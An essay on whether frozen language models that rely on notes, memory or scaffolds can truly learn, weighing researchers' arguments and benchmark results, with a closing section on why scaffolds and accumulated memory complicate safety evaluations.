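An adapter trained on a failure and a note written about the same failure both keep the lesson outside the original weights. Many researchers would say that only the system with the adapter has learned. Some would say that both have, and a few that neither has. The dispute is partly about what "learn" means and partly about what frozen models will be able to do. Experiments can settle the second part.

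### Learning as a change in the weights

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, made the practical case in a June 2025 essay, which *Dwarkesh's problems with LLMs* (2025) quotes. After many hours building small tools with language models, he found it hard to get "normal humanlike labor" out of them. His human editors had become very good through months of feedback, but all he could do for a model was rewrite its instructions. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake and giving the next one written notes about what went wrong, a method that would teach nobody to play.

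Patel accepts that models improve within a session. When he writes an essay with one, its suggestions are bad at first and become good after he has rewritten a few paragraphs, but the improvement is lost by the next session. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he points out that AI companies pay for practice environments that teach models to use a web browser or Excel. He argues that this effort is wasted if models will soon learn on the job, and that human-like AI isn't close if they won't. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with Patel that the problem is important.

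Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, objects to how language models are trained. He told Patel in September 2025 that the models imitate what people write and have no goal for judging whether an action turned out well. He also thinks that no advance training can cover the details of a particular job or life, so an agent has to learn from its own experience.

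The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes gave the most detailed argument in a 2026 essay. His standard for real continual learning is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that started from random weights and learned chess and Go by playing against itself. It kept changing its weights, built new knowledge on old, and found strategies that nobody had shown it. Longer contexts and better notes, he argues, only help a model keep track of information. He says no set of notes could replace the twenty years of learning that make a 15-year-old an expert, and no context could turn GPT-2 into GPT-5. He adds that this doesn't mean language models are stupid or can't reach superintelligence.

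The three critics want different things. Patel wants an assistant that improves over six months, and would presumably accept any method that achieves this. Sutton could object that Qwen's training in Continual-ARC was imitation of a stronger model. Byrnes doubts that a closed group of language models could invent useful concepts and train them into their own weights. He also doesn't count a network that instantly generates LoRA adapters from documents as learning, so for him a change in the weights is necessary but not sufficient.

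### The model and its memory as one system

In February 2026, Patel asked Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, when an AI would match a video editor with six months on the job. Amodei replied that "there's real learning that happens in context", though he called it a little weaker and more short-term than the learning people do at work. He thinks large-scale training and in-context learning "may just be enough" for what he calls a country of geniuses in a data center. Anthropic is also working on models that learn on the job, and he saw a good chance of success within a year or two.

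Amodei's main example is programming. A new engineer may take six months to understand a company's code, while a model can read it into its context and start work. Patel answered that programming is unusual because so much of what the worker needs is already written in the code, whereas an editor's sense of what an audience likes isn't in any file.

They also disagreed about context length. Amodei said that a million tokens can amount to days of human learning. If a million tokens were worth a full week, six months would take about 26 million. Patel noted that context windows had grown very little since GPT-4 Turbo's 128,000 tokens, and that users report worse results with very long ones. Amodei regards this as an engineering problem, which may arise when companies serve longer contexts than they trained on. That may be right, but Du and colleagues found large performance losses well inside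 the advertised window, so a bigger window alone wouldn't give a model six months of usable experience.

Letta, a company that grew out of an early memory system called MemGPT, has a more formal version of this position. It defines an agent as a pair (θ, C), where θ is the weights and C the context. Two copies of a model with different contexts can behave like two different agents. Over a long series of tasks, the aim is to keep the total error low:

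Σ Lₜ(θₜ, Cₜ)

Here Lₜ is the error on task t. Most research on continual learning changes θ between tasks, but changing C can also reduce the sum. Letta prefers changing C because people can read it, undo a bad change and move it to a newer model. Letta hopes that an agent's memories will one day be worth more than the weights.

By this definition the agent does learn, but how well it learns still depends on θ. In 2026, Letta conceded that models are excellent at using context but "do not reliably create durable context for future tasks". Its remedy, according to its list of research posts, is a memory model trained by reinforcement learning. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, an online essay, similarly proposes rewarding a model for notes that help on similar tasks and do no harm on dissimilar ones, with a penalty for length. The idea is untested, and the penalty might produce dense notes that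 people can't easily read.

In a comic dialogue in *Memento-Skills*, a student likens a frozen model that has a growing memory to a game character that gets better items without levelling up. Both sides of the dispute can use this comparison. A character with a better sword wins fights it used to lose, so the player has made progress, but the character is no stronger without the sword.

### Notes first, weights later

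A third group sees memory as a first stage, after which its contents should move into the weights. O'Neill and Partridge (2026), in *Continual learning and the post monolith AI era*, start from the computer memory that long contexts take up. While a model works through a text, the software stores a key and a value vector for every token at every layer. For Llama 3.1 8B, this is 65,536 numbers per token, or about 131 kilobytes at two bytes each. The weights take up about 16 gigabytes, so the stored vectors take up more space than the weights after roughly 122,000 tokens. Weights are more compact because many pieces of information share the same numbers. O'Neill and Partridge work for Baseten, which sells computing services that companies use to run their own models, so the conclusion that memory should move into the weights suits their employer.

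The online essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes the problem as a kind of amnesia. A model has an enormous memory from training and a large one in its context, but nothing passes from the context into the trained memory. In an interview with Sequoia Capital, Jessy Lin of Engram says the main bottleneck for useful models is now understanding new and changing situations, rather than raw intelligence. Lin wants to build that understanding into the weights as deeply as pretraining does.

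Letta also partly belongs to this group, because it expects developers to distill notes into weights eventually, mainly for efficiency. The notes can supply practice conversations for fine-tuning or grading criteria for reinforcement learning. If developers keep the notes as the master copy, they can repeat the training whenever they replace the model, which Self-Direction's adapters don't allow for.

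*Learning, Fast and Slow* suggests that it may be better not to move everything into the weights. Its method optimizes the context while training the weights, so that the context quickly picks up the details of a task and the weights slowly learn more general habits of reasoning. Compared with reinforcement learning alone, the method needed up to three times fewer samples and reached higher scores. The trained model also stayed up to 70% closer to the original, measured by the kind of distance that self-distillation uses. It forgot less and then learned a second task more easily, probably because the context supplied information that training would otherwise have had to put into the weights.

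### Could an expert live from a notebook?

Much of the first position rests on an analogy. Suppose a woman can't form new long-term memories but keeps a notebook and reads it every morning. She can avoid yesterday's mistakes, but it is hard to believe she could become a surgeon or a violinist this way.

The analogy may be too generous to a frozen model. Henry Molaison lost the ability to form new conscious memories after brain surgery in 1953. The psychologist Brenda Milner had him trace a star that he could see only in a mirror, and he got better at it over three days, although he didn't remember having done it before. His brain had kept the skill without a notebook, which a frozen model can't do because its weights don't change.

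The best reply is that the woman in the analogy starts as a beginner, while the model has already been trained. It is more like an experienced surgeon who loses her memory and moves to a new hospital. She would need to know where the equipment is and how her colleagues work, and she could get most of that from good notes. A model can also read the whole notebook before every task, whereas Amodei thinks reading a million words would take him days or weeks.

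The memory can also hold raw records instead of written advice. Patel's saxophone students get only instructions, but a scaffold can keep the complete record of every lesson. Amodei suggested that a model doing the video editor's job could look through all of Patel's past edits and ask his staff questions. Examples can convey a taste that nobody has put into words, and in several of the experiments with notes, raw records worked better than the model's own summaries. Such records wouldn't help with moving one's fingers on a saxophone, but they might help with choosing clips.

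Continual-ARC gives some support to each side. With all of GLM's files in its context, Qwen did about as well on returning tasks as it did after training, but it was hardly any better at unseen ones. External memory may therefore be enough for a frozen model to apply skills it already has to a new job, but not to learn new skills.

### Concepts that depend on other concepts

Byrnes has a more specific reason for thinking that notes can't replace training. Most sentences in a linear algebra textbook make sense only to a reader who already understands the concepts they build on. A sentence about eigenvectors, for example, makes no sense to someone who doesn't know what a matrix is. Byrnes therefore predicts that a model with no linear algebra in its training data, but with several textbooks on the subject in its context, couldn't answer hard questions that go beyond the textbooks or develop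 the subject further.

His explanation is that when a model processes a word, its fifth layer can use what the fourth layer computed for earlier words, but not what the fortieth did. If it takes forty layers to work out what a matrix is, the early layers can't use the result when they process the sentence about eigenvectors. The model has to build each new concept from the first layers again, and the number of layers limits how many concepts can build on one another. A human student doesn't have this limit, because her brain changes as she studies and she starts the next page with what she now understands.

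Critics reply that the model can write a conclusion from its last layer as text, which its first layer processes on the next pass. Byrnes answers that this text is only one more page of a textbook the model doesn't understand, and that the model comes to it "with fresh eyes" every time.

Writing can do more than that answer suggests. Finding a good explanation is often much harder than following it. Reinforcement learning could also train a model to write explanations that suit its early layers, and to try another when one doesn't help. Written results can also shorten the chain of concepts. Once the model has written down that a certain matrix makes a certain vector three times as long, later steps may need only the vector and the number 3. Byrnes would say that a model can follow such steps without understanding them, just as it can imitate a Turing machine. But his own test is whether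 the model can answer new questions, and a model that did so reliably would pass, whatever method it used.

The layer argument also doesn't settle whether a large model that is allowed to write thousands of pages of notes could learn linear algebra. It shows that one pass can't build an unlimited series of new concepts, each based on the last, but not how many layers a concept needs.

Nobody has run the linear algebra test, but Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) ran a similar one in *Introducing talkie*. They trained a series of models on text from before 1931, when there were no digital computers, and gave them Python programming problems with a few other Python functions in the context as examples. A problem counted as solved if any of 100 attempts was right. The models did far worse than models of the same design trained on the web, but performance improved slowly with model size. All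 their correct programs were either single simple lines or small changes to an example. For example, given a function that encoded a message by shifting every letter five places, a model wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus.

This looks more like Byrnes's prediction than like mastery of a new field. But the largest of these models, talkie, has only 13 billion weights, and much of its training text came from scans full of errors. The models also had only a handful of functions to learn from, not a textbook. The filter for later text missed some, since talkie has some information about the Second World War, but if that made any difference, it should have helped the model. The models did improve slowly with size, which Byrnes's argument doesn't predict.

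Under other conditions, models with fixed weights can infer new meanings from context very well. The newsletter Understanding AI claimed when OpenAI's o1 was new that language models seemed unable to learn new concepts after training. In *In-Context Algebra* (2025), Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues trained transformers on sequences of equations whose symbols stood for elements of a group, a mathematical structure such as the hours on a clock with addition. Each symbol's meaning changed from sequence to sequence, so a model could infer it only from the equations. If one equation is k + m = m, for example, k must be the element that works like zero. The models were almost always right, even for groups that hadn't appeared in training.

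These models had trained on exactly this kind of puzzle. The symbols were new, but the weights already contained the method for working out their meaning. The result shows that a model with frozen weights can learn some new meanings, but it leaves open whether ordinary pretraining teaches a method general enough to learn a whole new science.

CL-bench lies between these cases, because its contexts describe invented but fairly complete bodies of knowledge. Dou and colleagues report an average input of only 10,400 tokens and a maximum of 65,000, so a shortage of space in the context window doesn't explain the low success rates. About half of the tasks depend on the solution to an earlier one. However, an invented legal system still has courts, precedents and penalties, and a model already knows what those are. The benchmark therefore shows that models are poor at applying detailed new material,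 but not that they can't form new concepts.

### A program the model wrote itself

The argument for the second position is strongest when the memory contains programs. Suppose a model needs a thousand attempts to write a program that solves a type of puzzle. The scaffold saves the program, and from then on the system solves such puzzles at the first attempt. The system seems to have gained an ability, just as a company gains one when it writes software to do its accounts, even if its staff are no cleverer.

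Byrnes would probably reply that the model learned nothing by writing the program. He argues that a person who had read code day and night for a hundred years could do most programming jobs by combining familiar pieces in new ways, and shouldn't need to learn anything new. This argument may hold for much ordinary programming, but it makes his claim as hard to test as the claim that prompts only elicit existing skills. By the same reasoning, much of what human professionals call learning wouldn't count as learning.

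A better objection is that the ability belongs to the file and not to the model, because a much weaker model, or no model at all, could run the same program. The program is also narrow, like those in Continual-ARC's program library and most of the scripts that agents wrote for ARC-AGI-3. So the argument holds for the system of model and file together, and for tasks that recur. Showing more would require evidence that a library helps the model write the next, different program faster.

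### Telling elicitation from addition

In one sense the first position is true by definition, because a context can only bring out responses that the weights already support. In that sense, even an answer about the laws of an invented country is elicited, and no experiment could count against the claim.

It is more useful to ask where the information came from. Suppose a country's customs code could have been written in 1,024 equally plausible ways. A model that hasn't seen the code has a 1 in 1,024 chance of guessing the right version. If it applies the code correctly in 90% of cases after reading it, the ten bits needed to pick out the right version must have come from the context. The context added that knowledge, but it only elicited the ability to apply a written rule, which the model already had.

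A higher score isn't enough to tell whether notes gave a system new knowledge or helped it use what it already knew. If notes raise its success rate from 40% to 60%, they may have supplied facts it lacked, reminded it to use a method it knew, or just told it how to format its answers. Formatting instructions accounted for much of DeepSeek's gain in mathematics from GEPA. Extra attempts can also produce the same increase, and they produced most of Self-Direction's gain on GAIA.

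One way to test whether a note supplied something new is to sample many answers without it. If the model is right 2% of the time, the probability that at least one of 100 independent attempts is right is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. A note that raises the rate to 90% has mostly made the model more likely to give an answer it could already produce. If thousands of attempts without the note all fail, the note has probably supplied something new. The two cases have no natural dividing line, though, because almost any answer will turn up after enough attempts.

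Made-up rules are a more direct test, because a model can't have learned them in pretraining. Lenton and colleagues argue that models already know a great deal about applied fields such as coding and office work, so a gain on benchmarks in these fields may come partly from drawing out that knowledge. A run with the memory wiped shows how much the memory contributed, but not whether it contributed a new fact or a formatting tip, since wiping removes both. Replacing the memory with irrelevant notes of the same length is a useful further control, like the random vectors in the Memorilla experiment.

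Only unseen tasks can show that a system has improved beyond what it stored. But a task that is absent from the memory may still have been in the model's training data, especially if the benchmark is public and the model was trained after its release. Lenton and colleagues therefore check outside submissions on 50 private rules, half for the stream and half for the test on unseen tasks.

No experiment so far has combined all of these to test the claim that matters most to Byrnes. Such an experiment would need an invented subject in which later concepts depend on earlier ones, a system that studies it over many sessions, a control with its memory wiped, and final questions whose answers aren't in any stored note. Training a model's weights on the same material would show whether updating the weights makes the difference.

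### Why safety evaluators care

Whether an ability is elicited or added matters less for someone judging whether a model is dangerous. A system that needs stored notes to plan a cyberattack is as harmful as one that doesn't. AISafety.info points out that users will inevitably build scaffolds around a released model, and that prompts alone often don't bring out what it can do. Evaluators who test the model without a good scaffold may therefore underestimate its abilities.

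In December 2023, Tom Davidson and colleagues estimated how much techniques applied after initial training can improve a model, in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They expressed each improvement as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same result. If a scaffold helps as much as five times the compute would, the gain is 5. Most of the methods they reviewed had a gain of more than 5 on the relevant benchmark, and some more than 20. These figures come from published results, not new experiments. They also include methods that fine-tune the model, so they aren't estimates for frozen weights alone.

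Scaffolds didn't always help that much. In 2024, the evaluation group METR compared versions of GPT-4 on agent tasks. OpenAI's further training had raised the success rate by about 26 percentage points, while METR's own improvements to prompts and tools added about 8, a gain that could have been due to chance.

With current models, the scaffold's effect ranges from very small, as in Meta-Harness's search on TerminalBench-2, to very large, as when GPT-6 Astra kept its reasoning between calls on ARC-AGI-3. Evaluators therefore can't test with a plain scaffold and then add a fixed amount to the score to account for better ones. They have to try strong scaffolds on the abilities they are worried about.

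METR's guidelines for this work separate real failures from spurious ones, such as a badly formatted command, that modest extra work could fix. A spurious failure is not evidence that a model is safe. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, signatories should match the elicitation that people misusing a model could realistically achieve, and their tests should reflect the scaffolds and tools the model is likely to have in use. ARC Prize's standard setup has a different aim, so the same model can rightly score low there and high in a safety test.

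Memory makes safety testing harder because evaluators usually test a model before its release, when its memory is empty. After a year of use, the weights may be the same while the scaffold holds thousands of notes, programs and records of what worked, none of which the original test covered. Evaluators could start some tests with a memory an agent has built up over a long period of work, and repeat them as deployed memories grow. They could also read much of what has changed, since the memory is mostly text and code.
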